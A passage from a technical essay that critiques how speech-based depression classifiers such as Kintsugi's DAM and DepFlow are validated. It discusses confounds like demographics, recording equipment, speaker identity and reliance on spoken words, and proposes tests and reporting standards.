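But the text-only model that Abramenko and colleagues trained on the same data reached 0.747, which is 0.247 above chance. By that measure, the words could account for 85% of DAM's accuracy above chance. Adding the 0.19 that remained when the words were fixed gives 0.437, far more than DAM's total of 0.29 above chance.

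Part of the reason is that AUCs don't add, even when two cues are completely separate. With bell curves and unrelated errors, the z-values for 0.69 and 0.747 combine in the same way as those for Kintsugi's teacher model:

√(0.496² + 0.665²) = 0.830

The corresponding AUC is 0.80, close to DAM's actual 0.79, so the large total does not prove that the voice and the words carry the same information. The small gain from adding transcripts to Kintsugi's audio model suggests that they probably do overlap, though.

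The share assigned to the words depends on the calculation:

| Calculation | Share from the words |
|---|---|
| Drop in AUC when the words are fixed (0.10 / 0.29) | 34% |
| Above-chance AUC of the words alone (0.247 / 0.29) | 85% |
| Average of these two | 60% |
| Drop in the squared z-value when the words are fixed | 62% |

None of these is the correct share. The drop in AUC includes any damage from cloning, and the 0.747 comes from a different model. A single-voice test of DAM would replace the 0.747 with a figure for DAM itself, but it would not settle which calculation to use.

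Overlap can also hide a strong reliance on words. For example, a classifier might add a voice score and a word score with equal weight, where each score alone would give an AUC of 0.76. The next table shows what happens if the two scores are unrelated among people with the same label, and if they are closely related.

| Correlation between voice and word scores | Both differ | Only the voice differs | Only the words differ |
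|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In the second row, fixing the words lowers the AUC by only 0.01, although the words make up half of every score. A company could run a large, careful fixed-passage test on this classifier, find almost no drop, and conclude that the words don't matter. But a different choice of words could change a user's score as much as a different voice. The single-voice test would reveal the company's mistake, because the AUC would be 0.76 instead of the 0.5 expected if the words didn't matter.

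## What else could explain accuracy that survives fixed words

Abramenko and colleagues take DAM's AUC of 0.67 to 0.69 on the clones as evidence that it detects signs of depression in the voice. But a clone also has roughly the age, sex and accent of its speaker, and some cloning systems copy the room and the microphone too. If any of these differ between the positive and negative speakers, a classifier can beat chance on a fixed passage without detecting depression.

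### Age, sex and accent

A classifier can't gain much accuracy from the speaker's sex alone. As with failed clones, the AUC rises above 0.5 by half the difference between the two groups, here in the proportion of women. If 65% of the positive speakers and 53% of the negative ones are women, a program that ranked every woman above every man would have an AUC of 0.56.

Age could matter more. The standard deviation of age in Kintsugi's data is about 17 years. Assuming ages follow a bell curve with that spread in both groups, age alone would give an AUC of 0.58 if the positive speakers were five years younger on average, and 0.66 if they were ten years younger. Adding the difference in sex to the ten-year gap would bring the AUC to about 0.67, the same as DAM's result on the clones reading *1984*.

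These gaps are hypothetical, and a classifier would do somewhat worse because it can only estimate a speaker's age. But neither Abramenko and colleagues nor Polle and colleagues report how well age and sex predict their labels, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy age and sex explain. This omission also affects Polle and colleagues' Japanese results. If depression is more common among young women in both countries, a classifier trained on clones could apply that pattern to real Japanese speakers.

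Having everyone read the same text doesn't prevent this kind of error. For *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments*, Jeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) recorded 89 older Koreans with mild cognitive impairment reading one passage aloud, most of them in two or three successive years. Their best classifier used formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. It wrongly flagged 38% of the recordings of women who weren't depressed, compared with 9% for men who weren't depressed. Formants differ between the sexes, and the researchers suspect that the classifier treated that difference as a sign of depression. Other health problems can interfere too. In the same recordings, speech timing was associated with depression until the researchers adjusted for cognitive test scores.

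The simplest check is to train a classifier on age and sex alone and test it on the same speakers. An AUC of 0.53 would mean that age and sex explain little of DAM's performance on the clones, while an AUC of 0.66 would mean they could explain nearly all of it.

A tester can also calculate AUC using only pairs of positive and negative speakers who have the same sex and are within five years of each other in age. AUC is already calculated from pairs, so this is easy and needs no new clones. If the AUC falls from 0.69 to 0.58, most of the apparent signal came from age and sex.

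Another option is to recruit matched groups, as *Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening* (2024) did with 152 depressed and 118 healthy people. Their average ages were 31.7 and 31.0, and about two-thirds of each group were women. The paper reports no significant difference in education, but 33% of the depressed group had 12 years of schooling or less, compared with 23% of the healthy group. With samples of this size, a gap can help a classifier even if it isn't statistically significant.

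Demographic cues are unlikely to explain all of the accuracy in every case. In people with bipolar disorder, *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found 1,709 acoustic features that were still associated with depression severity after adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and antipsychotic dose. It is unknown whether the same is true of the features DAM uses.

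### Voices the model already knows

A classifier can also do well by recognising individual speakers. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much this can inflate accuracy on DAIC-WOZ. They cut the 189 interviews into 6,545 segments and set aside 38 people as test speakers. Half of those people's segments (714) became the test set. One training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. The second had 4,403 of those segments plus the test speakers' other 714, so it was the same size but included their voices.

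A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model was 97.65% accurate when it had trained on other segments from the test speakers, and 58.74% accurate when it hadn't. The lower figure is close to guessing, since another model scored 54.76% by apparently giving every segment the same label, and a difference of four points means very little with only 38 test speakers. The best model in the study reached 70.31% on unfamiliar speakers.

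The researchers also tested whether the features that the wav2vec model used to detect depression could identify the speaker. The features identified the speaker in 91% of test segments, compared with fewer than 3% expected from guessing. Training the model to suppress this information reduced the figure to 67%, but the model's accuracy in detecting depression was still 94.78% on familiar speakers and 62.36% on unfamiliar ones.

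Some of the gap may not come from the voice, because each person gave only one interview. A familiar speaker's segments therefore also shared a room, microphone position, mood and often a topic with segments in the training set. Information about identity doesn't always help, either. *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement* (2022) found that partly removing it made depression classifiers more accurate.

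Cloning doesn't solve the problem of familiar speakers, because a good clone of a familiar voice is also familiar. The only solution is to keep each speaker's recordings in either the training set or the test set, as Polle and colleagues did and as Abramenko and colleagues say they did. (The discrepancy in Kintsugi's participant counts is 686 people. If each of them was in the test group and one other, they would make up 13% of the test speakers.)

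Keeping speakers separate between the training and test sets stops a model from scoring well by memorising who is depressed, but the model can still learn that people with a certain type of voice are more often depressed, and this will help it on the test set because new people there have that type of voice.

A tester can train a small classifier on speaker embeddings alone to see how much a general impression of the voice could explain. This classifier will probably beat chance. *Significance of Speaker Embeddings and Temporal Context for Depression Detection* (2021) used embeddings for this purpose. The speaker-verification encoders that Kintsugi tried also beat chance, but they were fine-tuned on depression labels, so they may have captured more than the speaker's identity.

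Embeddings also contain pitch and voice quality, which may change with mood, so it is better to compute them from a recording made on another day, when the person's mood may have been different. If a classifier using those embeddings did as well as DAM does on the clones, lasting characteristics of the voice would be enough to explain DAM's result.

### Rooms and microphones

Sometimes a classifier doesn't need the voice. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on the 275 interviews in E-DAIC, using the full recordings, only the parts without speech, or only the first second. The first second contained no speech in 84% of the interviews, and in many of the others the voice was the experimenter's.

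The table shows weighted F1 scores for three sets of features.

| Features | Full recording | Silence only | First second |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| eGeMAPS, 88 acoustic measures | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| ComParE, 6,373 acoustic measures | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Always guessing "not depressed" | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The last row matters because only 66 of the 275 people were depressed, so a program that called everyone healthy would be right for 76% of them. Its F1 would be 0.86 for the healthy group and zero for the depressed group, which averages to 0.66 when weighted by group size. The wav2vec score of 0.74 on silence is only 0.08 better than this guess, which ignores the recording. With about 55 people in the test set, that difference could be luck. Removing background noise lowered the wav2vec scores to 0.68 or 0.69, which is consistent with the classifier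 using noise, but this drop is also small.

The scores for the first second and the full recording agree to two decimal places in five of six comparisons, counting the versions with noise removed. This is odd for such different inputs, and someone should check the code before relying on the result. The table does show that the full interviews gave these classifiers no measurable advantage over silence or a single second, except that eGeMAPS did better on full interviews than on silence.

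Other datasets provide stronger evidence. Given only the silent parts of recordings of people who stutter, Jouaiti and Ma's classifier identified where each recording was made, with a weighted F1 of 0.89. They also cite a study of the Pitt corpus, a standard dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease, in which silence alone gave nearly 100% accuracy.

Equipment can even reverse an apparent sign of depression. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, one German clinic recorded people on an iPad and another used a Samsung tablet. At the first clinic, patients telling a negative story had more jitter and shimmer than healthy people, but at the second they had less. The researchers attribute this to the recording conditions, so these measures are less dependable than the results for positive stories suggested. An earlier classifier had reached an AUC of 0.93 at the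 first clinic, but models trained on that clinic's data reached only 0.63 at the second.

Because Kintsugi's participants used their own devices, an old phone or a noisy home could go with low income, which could in turn go with depression. Several checks would show whether such cues have survived cloning:

- **Score the silence.** Cut the pauses out of the clones, join them together and run the classifier on the result. An AUC clearly above 0.5 suggests that the clones contain traces of the room or the device, although audible breaths could also contribute.
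- **Denoise the references.** Make a second set of clones from cleaned-up recordings. If the AUC stays the same, background noise probably wasn't important. A fall is harder to interpret, because noise reduction can also remove breathiness.
- **Add the same noise to every clone.** It should be loud enough to cover any copied hiss but leave the speech clear. The noise may also mask quiet details of the voice, so the tester should look separately at clones from the quietest references. If the AUC falls for the whole set but not for those, copied noise was probably helping the classifier.
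- **Compare people with the same device.** Neither of the noise checks removes echo or the colouring of a microphone. Where the type of phone is on record, the tester can count only pairs of speakers who used the same one.

### DAM's consistency penalty

The consistency penalty that Kintsugi used to train DAM's first encoder may have made DAM more likely to use cues of this kind. The formula for two clips of the same voice is

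penalty = (score of clip 1 − score of clip 2)² / 4

If the scores are 1.0 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.04, and if they are equal it is zero. In the training loss, the penalty had 40 times the weight of the loss based on the questionnaires. With the penalty, balanced sensitivity for depression rose from 67.5% to 69.7%. Abramenko and colleagues introduced it to reduce overfitting and the effect of unreliable questionnaire answers. The idea is sensible because a person's depression should not change from one half-minute to the next.

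However, other things besides depression stay the same across a person's clips. In Kintsugi's data, those clips all come from the same few minutes, so the speaker's age, accent and anatomy are constant, and usually the phone and the room are too. Suppose variation in pitch, which changes from clip to clip, and the sound of a cheap microphone, which doesn't, predict the questionnaire total equally well. Only a model that relies on pitch incurs the penalty, so training should favour the microphone.

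This is an inference from the formula, and Abramenko and colleagues don't test it. The penalty can't make a useless cue useful, because the model still has to predict the questionnaire totals. But the improvement on new speakers isn't evidence against the inference. If a type of phone or accent is more common among depressed people in the training set, it will probably be more common among depressed people in the test set too.

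Anyone can test part of this with the released model. Ten people could each speak for 30 seconds while several phones record at once. The speech in each set of recordings would be identical, so any difference in DAM's scores would come from the phones. Kintsugi's former team could test the role of age, sex and accent by comparing the models trained with and without the penalty, counting only pairs of speakers who are similar in those traits. If the penalty's advantage disappeared, it probably came from those traits.

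A developer who wanted to keep the penalty could apply it to clips that the same person recorded on different devices. This would discourage the model from relying on the device but would still reward it for relying on age, sex and accent.

### Depressed now or prone to depression

Even a classifier that ignored age, sex and equipment might be detecting a lasting tendency towards depression (a trait) rather than current depression (a state). People prone to depression may sound different from others even when they are well. A score based on this trait could still help find people at risk, but it would be useless for tracking symptoms between appointments because it would hardly change when a patient recovered.

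There is some evidence of such traits in bipolar disorder. *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States* used both the sound and the language of patients' speech. Its classifiers distinguished patients in remission from healthy people with an AUC of 0.874, and depressed patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.805. If the classifiers had detected only current mood, the AUC should have been lower for patients in remission than for depressed patients. Medication might explain part of this result. The AUC for distinguishing depressed patients from those in remission was 0.760, so current mood also made some difference.

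The labels in the two cloning studies can't separate a speaker's current state from a lasting trait. In Kintsugi's data, all of a person's clips share the same questionnaire totals. Polle and colleagues required a past diagnosis for their positive group, so that group is partly defined by a history of depression.

The strongest test compares two clones of the same person reading the same passage, one made from recordings in a month when symptoms were more severe and one from a month when they were less severe. Sex, accent and anatomy are the same in both, so they can't explain a difference in the scores. The result is the share of people whose clone from the more severe month scores higher, which would be 50% by chance. If the true share is 60%, a test with about 190 people has an 80% chance of detecting the difference from chance.

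Each person should use the same device both times. The sample should include people who got worse as well as people who got better. If everyone improved, the classifier might be responding to something else that changed over time, such as familiarity with the app.

Nobody seems to have published this test with clones, but several studies have followed people's real voices over time. *Identifying Vocal and Facial Biomarkers of Depression in Large-Scale Remote Recordings*, by Hidalgo Julia, Lewis and colleagues, is the largest discussed here. It covers 4,875 recordings of 954 people with symptoms of depression, who described a recent emotional experience up to six times over about four months. The analysis separated each person's average from their changes around it. People spoke faster and louder when they were less depressed than usual. Two measures related to voice quality differed between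 more and less depressed people but didn't vary significantly as a person's depression changed.

Changes in the voice were of little practical use for prediction. Each person's average PHQ-8 total explained 49% of the variance in the totals, and adding the acoustic measures raised this to 53%. A model that used the voice, the words and the face together, but had no information about who was speaking, explained only 7%.

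Emden, Richter and colleagues (2026) found even weaker results in *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark*, which used 3,151 weekly voice diaries from 284 German speakers. Across patients and healthy people, the best audio model explained 6% of the variance in depression scores and the best single text model explained 34%. Among patients alone, only the text models had meaningful predictive power, so the audio models may have detected differences between patients and healthy people rather than how depressed the patients were. Even a text model was close to chance at detecting when someone had become slightly or moderately worse.

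*Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) dealt mainly with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), using 13,600 daily video diaries from 219 people who had responded to the attack on the World Trade Center. The researchers measured average pitch, pitch range, loudness and word duration. Each person's averages were very stable, with correlations of about 0.98 between two halves of their recordings, but day-to-day changes in these measures had correlations of less than 0.04 with that day's symptoms. The symptom ratings weren't just noise, because the language of the diaries did track them. A neural network might still find a signal that these four simple measures miss, but the results show that a voice measurement can be stable and accurate yet almost unrelated to how someone is doing that day.

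These findings suggest that the fixed-passage test could be biased towards traits. Cloning systems copy timbre well, and in Hidalgo Julia and colleagues' data, voice quality differed between people but did not track changes within each person. Speaking rate tracked those changes, but many cloning systems set their own pace. A clone could therefore keep much of what marks someone as prone to depression but lose much of what shows they are depressed now. This too is an inference, since nobody has compared clones of the same person at different levels of severity.

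Jeon and colleagues' recordings come closest to a fixed-passage test that follows people over time. Over the three years, 18 of the 89 participants changed between depressed and not depressed, some more than once, for a total of 21 changes. Formants, but not pitch, were associated with the severity of depression. The researchers describe one analysis as measuring change within each person, but it uses raw depression scores rather than deviations from each person's own average, so differences between people may have contributed to the result. *Digital Voice Journaling for Depressive Symptoms in Youth* found that the second formant rose in young people who improved while keeping voice journals, which is some support for a real change. It would be more convincing if the classifier's score moved in the right direction in most of the 21 cases, but Jeon and colleagues don't report whether it did.

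Better recordings for this purpose already exist. *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression* describes the RADAR-CNS project, in which 461 patients completed a scripted speech task and a free speech task every two weeks for 18 months. Whoever holds those recordings could run DAM on the scripted speech, without cloning any voices, and see whether each patient's score rises and falls with their symptoms.

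## What to do with a model that relies on words

Whether a classifier's heavy reliance on words is a fault depends on what its makers have promised and what people use it for.

### Evidence or shortcut

In several studies, the words predicted depression about as well as the voice, or better. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* used interviews with 92 patients with bipolar disorder to detect moderate to severe depression. The AUC was 0.700 for the voice, 0.699 for the words and 0.762 for both together. *Beyond Acoustic Features* (Maran, Gabirondo and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 Spanish-speaking patients with 71 healthy people. The AUC was 0.79 for the voice, 0.86 for the words and 0.86 for both together.

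Some of the Spanish questions were about depressive symptoms, which gives a classifier that uses the words an advantage. But several of the strongest predictors had little to do with the topic. Patients used more verbs, fewer nouns, a smaller vocabulary, and shorter sentences. A transcript therefore captures what people talk about and some of how they express themselves.

This evidence is enough to justify relying on words in a tool that people use voluntarily to find out whether they need help, if its makers don't claim that it ignores words. Removing the words would probably make the tool less accurate.

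A false claim about what a model relies on is a fault even if the model's scores are accurate. It does the most harm when the topic of conversation varies, as in telehealth calls. Correcting DAM's model card would fix this problem without changing the model.

A model that relies on words may raise privacy concerns even if it never produces a transcript. Abramenko and colleagues avoided transcription for privacy and consent reasons, and DAM doesn't transcribe speech either. A single depression score reveals very little about a conversation, but the 768 numbers from DAM's second encoder may reveal more, because Kintsugi trained that encoder to reproduce a language model's summary of the transcript. A company that deleted the audio but stored those numbers might still have the gist of what each patient said. Nobody seems to have tested how much of it someone could recover. Consent is a problem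 even if nothing is stored, because a person who agrees to have their voice analyzed hasn't agreed to have their words analyzed. If a clinic or employer allows the software only because it supposedly ignores what people say, reliance on words is enough to rule it out.

People can also choose their words to get the result they want. Li and colleagues designed DepFlow to address "camouflaged depression", in which people talk cheerfully or neutrally while depressed. Monaro, Toncini and colleagues (2018) note in *The Detection of Malingering* that other people fake depression to get compensation from insurers, and that the symptoms aren't difficult to imitate.

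*Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025), a review of 105 studies, argues in its introduction that the voice is harder to control than words, but it doesn't test this claim. Anyone who knows that depressed people tend to speak slowly can deliberately slow their speech.

Questionnaire labels are little help in testing whether people can fake a classifier's score. Someone who hides their depression in conversation may also hide it on the PHQ-9 and be labeled healthy. A classifier that correctly detected their depression from the voice would then appear wrong. A better test would ask people to pretend to be well or depressed and measure how much the score changes. Until someone does this, a classifier that relies on words is a poor choice for insurance claims, hiring or any other setting where people gain from a particular score,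 and there is little more reason to trust one that relies on the voice.

### New topics, new languages and repeated use

A change of topic is a problem for classifiers that use words. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found an average accuracy of 84% for structured clinical interviews and 70% for free conversation between patients and therapists, though the two groups of studies probably differ in other ways too. A clearer example is an earlier study that the bipolar researchers discuss, in which the most useful word for detecting current depression was "admission". They doubt that this would work outside a large hospital. Developers should test such a classifier on any new kind of conversation before using it there.

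A change of language also affects the voice. The classifier that Polle and colleagues trained on real English speech scored only 0.594 on Japanese paragraph readings, compared with 0.648 for one trained on Japanese readings. Everyone within each language read the same text, so differences in what people said can't explain the poor transfer. The Japanese speakers were older (51 on average, compared with 37), which may have contributed.

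Words can sometimes remain useful to a classifier after translation. The AUC of 0.699 for the words of bipolar patients came from Korean transcripts that the researchers had machine-translated into English. Whether a classifier uses words therefore doesn't determine whether it will work in another language, and either kind needs new validation for each new language.

The evidence is most contradictory on tracking patients over time. The bipolar study also tried to detect when a patient had become moderately or severely depressed since the last visit. The AUC was 0.695 for changes in the voice and 0.344 for changes in the words, which is worse than guessing. These figures favor the voice, but only 24 of the 212 intervals between visits included such a change, so the standard error of the 0.695 is about 0.06. The result also depends on how worsening is defined. When the researchers instead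 looked for a rise of at least 50% in the symptom score, the AUC was 0.631 for the words and only 0.552 for the voice and words together.

In larger studies of voice diaries, by Emden and colleagues and by Yeh and colleagues, language tracked symptoms better than the voice did. A developer who removes the words from a monitoring tool might therefore remove the part that works. It would be safer to first compare how well the words and the voice track symptoms in the tool's own patients.

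### Correcting the claim

The easiest remedy is to state that the score depends on words. The company Ellipsis Health already does this. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested the company's model on 2,007 recorded calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. The model adds a score from the audio to a score from the transcript. The case managers had read the PHQ-9 aloud during the calls, so annotators cut those passages from the transcripts and covered them with white noise in the audio. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the cut-off. On the 671 calls held back for the final test, sensitivity and specificity averaged 73% at the balanced threshold, though the model scored the most severely depressed people too low.

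Three of the researchers worked for Ellipsis, which ran the analysis. Another limitation is that the audio model received only the member's speech, while the text model's transcript also included the case manager's words. Case managers may ask different questions when someone seems depressed, as the interviewer in DAIC-WOZ did, so the text model could have picked up their judgement. A declaration that a model relies on words should therefore also state whose words it uses.

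From an honest model card for DAM, readers would learn that the model takes only audio but that its score can depend on what people say, and that Kintsugi trained part of it to imitate a text model. Publishing the average score and the accuracy for each prompt would also help, because users need to know if people who talk about a favourite holiday score lower than equally depressed people who talk about sport.

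Disclosing that the model relies on words would also allow Kintsugi's successors to use transcripts directly. The gain would be small, because DAM already does about as well as the teacher model, which was given transcripts.

### Restricting use to a set passage

A developer can instead keep the model and have everyone read the same text. The model may still respond to words, but the words no longer differ between people. This suits a clinic that can give patients a paragraph to read on a phone, but not software that runs in the background of a call.

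How much accuracy is lost by having people read a passage aloud depends on the task it replaces. In Polle and colleagues' data, reading a paragraph worked less well than answering a question about mood, but about as well as answering one about the weekend. Maran and colleagues' review of 105 studies found no significant difference in accuracy between speaking tasks, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

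The developer has to validate the model again on real people reading aloud, because clones show only roughly how well it would do. If the true AUC is 0.70 and 40% of the readers are positive, about 460 people would give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05. The developer also has to check the thresholds, because Kintsugi set DAM's on people talking freely, and reading aloud could raise or lower everyone's score.

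People who read slowly because of poor literacy, poor eyesight or an unfamiliar language could get misleading scores, so the validation should include them. If people will be tested repeatedly, it should also include some who have read the passage many times, because their reading may become faster and flatter with practice, whatever their mood.

### Retraining against the words

Retraining is harder, but it is the only remedy that could make the original claim true. A common method is adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to recover the unwanted information from the first network's output.

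Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2026), in *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection*, used it to make a depression classifier less dependent on speaker identity. One part of their system turns each 30-second segment into a list of numbers. From those numbers, a detector predicts depression and an adversary guesses the speaker. The detector and the adversary both learn to do their jobs better, but training adjusts the first part to help the detector and hinder the adversary. A "gradient reversal layer" does this by flipping the sign of the adversary's correction on its way back:

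change to the first part = −step size × (gradient of the depression error − λ × gradient of the adversary's error)

The gradient measures how a small change in the network would affect each error. The developer sets λ according to how much accuracy they are willing to lose to remove the unwanted information. When λ is zero, the adversary has no effect.

The adversary raised F1 by 3.3%, to 94.2%, on the Italian Androids interviews. But it was not designed to remove the words, and the classifier also received transcripts. To reduce reliance on words, the adversary has to predict something about them.

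Even a good adversary can't completely separate the voice from the words. *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (2026) found that the words constrain the overall shape of the pitch contour, so even representations designed to hold only linguistic content retain some information about pitch. Removing everything related to the words would therefore remove some prosody too. Removing speaker identity would also remove useful information. Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023), in *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics*, found that some features that help to recognise a speaker also carry signs of depression.

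Kintsugi's former team could start with the simpler step of removing the encoder that imitates BERT. Their Model 3, which lacks it, was nearly as accurate as DAM. Model 3 could still pick up words through its Whisper encoder, so the team could then add an adversary trained to recover BERT's 768 numbers from that encoder's output. This would use the same transcripts and text model as before, but to remove information about the words instead of adding it.

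### How DepFlow works

DepFlow, which Li and colleagues published in January 2026, combines adversarial training with synthetic speech. It adds clips of depressed-sounding voices saying neutral or cheerful things, to weaken the link between gloomy words and depression in the training data. Li and colleagues built it from DAIC-WOZ, where they had found that depressed people's utterances were more often negative.

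1. Train an encoder to recognise depression in the voice. It reduces WavLM's features for an utterance to 32 numbers, from which one network predicts the speaker's PHQ-8 severity level. One adversary tries to identify the speaker and another tries to identify the content.
2. Average the 32 numbers over each person's utterances, and then over the people at each of five severity levels. This gives a typical "depression setting" for each level, and the system interpolates between them.
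3. Train a speech generator that takes a text, a speaker's voice and a depression setting. The setting changes the signals inside the generator by multiplying each by one number and adding another. The generator learned first from 110 people reading English, and then from DAIC-WOZ.
4. Collect the positive and neutral utterances from the DAIC-WOZ training transcripts. The generator speaks them in the training speakers' voices, with the depression setting that matches each speaker's PHQ-8 total.
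5. Add these clips to the real ones, for a total of 5,760 with equal numbers from depressed and other speakers, and train a depression detector on the mixture.

The encoder's 32 numbers predicted depression with an AUC of 0.693, so they still contained some of the depression signal. They also contained some information about the speaker's identity, since a speaker-verification test based on them had an error rate of 35.5%, whereas complete removal would give 50%.

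The content adversary is a weak point. HuBERT, a speech model, sorts very short stretches of sound into categories resembling speech sounds, and the adversary predicts which category is most common in the utterance. That category is almost no help in telling whether someone is describing a party or a funeral, so an encoder could defeat the adversary and still carry information about sentiment. A simple model could also explain 21% of the variation in HuBERT's features from the 32 numbers. Li and colleagues already had sentiment labels for the training utterances, so they could have trained a classifier to predict those labels from the 32 numbers. An AUC near 0.5 would have been much better evidence that the encoder did not encode sentiment.

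The generator also reproduces only some of the usual signs of depression. When the researchers raised the severity setting, the clips contained more silence and the vowels changed, but average pitch and pitch variation hardly did (average correlations of 0.06 with severity). Detectors trained on these clips would therefore learn little about monotonous speech.

The number of synthetic clips per person also varied widely, with 194 for each person in the severe group and 13 for each person with minimal symptoms. Only seven people in DAIC-WOZ have total scores of 20 or more, so a detector could learn their voices instead of what severe depression sounds like.

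### Did DepFlow reduce reliance on words?

Li and colleagues tested three detectors on the 47 people in the official test set. They also tried clips of the same kind of text made with CosyVoice 2, an ordinary cloning system with no depression setting. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups.

| Detector | No added clips | DepFlow clips | CosyVoice 2 clips |
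|---|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet | 0.482 | 0.526 | 0.459 |
| NUSD | 0.514 | 0.577 | 0.485 |
| HAREN-CTC | 0.525 | 0.551 | 0.510 |

DepFlow's clips improved all three detectors, and CosyVoice 2's made all three worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from the depressed-sounding delivery and not just from more data. That is plausible, but DepFlow's generator was trained on DAIC-WOZ recordings, so its clips may have helped simply because they sounded more like the test recordings.

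The improvements are small. The published rates imply that 14 of the 47 people were depressed. On average, each detector classified about one more person correctly with DepFlow's clips than without them. The detectors were also poor without the clips. Their averages of sensitivity and specificity were 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. They may have been responding to words, but doing so barely raised their accuracy above chance on this test set.

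Better detectors and a larger test set still wouldn't show whether the method had worked, because F1 on ordinary recordings doesn't measure reliance on words. Gloomy words probably go with depression in both the training data and the test interviews, so a detector that stopped using them would lose a helpful cue, and its F1 could well fall. The lower scores with CosyVoice 2's clips could mean that the clips had reduced reliance on words, but they could equally mean that the clips were bad training material.

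Strengthening the link between words and depression can also raise F1. *DepressGEN* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write pessimistic interview answers and a synthesiser to speak them slowly, with a flat volume and frequent pauses. Adding 48 synthetic depressed patients to EATD, a set of recordings of 162 Chinese students, raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.69 for a detector that used only the audio, and from 0.71 to 0.78 for one that also used the text. F1 improved in both DepressGEN and DepFlow, although they pair depressed voices with opposite kinds of words.

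Li and colleagues never measure reliance on words directly. They acknowledge that their results are "not establishing causal proof", but describe the gains as converging evidence that the detectors rely less on linguistic shortcuts. To check the generator, they had already made five versions of each of 940 test utterances, with the same words and speaker but a different severity setting. They could have tested reliance on words directly by running the detectors on these 4,700 clips to see whether the scores rose with the severity of the voice.

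### Testing before and after retraining

A direct test is to run the old and new classifiers on the same three sets of speech, all from people who were in neither classifier's training data. The figures below are invented.

| Classifier | Original recordings | Clones reading a set passage | One neutral voice, speakers' own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| After retraining, version A | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
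| After retraining, version B | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Version A is the successful one. It has almost stopped using the words and does slightly better with the voice, even though its AUC on the original recordings has fallen by 0.05. A developer who looked only at those recordings would choose Version B, which has the highest AUC on them, but its AUC on words alone has risen from 0.72 to 0.77.

The tester should also measure how much the words change each speaker's score. Each clone can read several cheerful and several gloomy texts. The difference between the average scores for the two sets is the effect of the words for that speaker. Dividing it by the standard deviation of scores across speakers makes it comparable between classifiers. If the average effect falls from 0.5 to 0.1 standard deviations after retraining, the retraining has worked for these texts. A conflict test would show whether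 the voice now influences the score more than the words do.

The speech for these tests should come from a different generator than the training clips. Otherwise the new classifier may do better only because it was trained on that generator's sound.

To show that the choice of words caused the improvement, the developer would need to train a third classifier. It would use the same number of clips from the same generator, with the same depression settings, but each group would have its usual mix of positive and negative utterances. If this classifier is just as insensitive to words as the one trained on cheerful and neutral text, the mismatch between voice and words didn't cause the improvement.

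### What to report

Abramenko and colleagues print both of their passages in full, but neither their paper nor Polle and colleagues' gives readers everything they need. A report of a fixed-passage test should include:

- the exact claim under test, and whether the testers retrained the classifier on synthetic speech
- the number of speakers and recordings, how the testers selected them, and how many speakers were positive at each cut-off
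- the cloning system and its version, the length of the reference recordings, whether the system received transcripts, and the number of clones per speaker
- the full text of every passage
- the number of failed clones among positive and negative speakers, and what the testers did with them
- the AUC for the same speakers' original recordings, same-words clones and fixed-passage clones, with confidence intervals for each AUC and each drop
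- the average score for each type of speech, and the sensitivity and specificity at the product's usual threshold
- the AUC of a text-only baseline, and of a classifier that uses only age and sex
- what the speakers agreed to, including whether they agreed to cloning
- each speaker's scores and labels, if the consent allows their release
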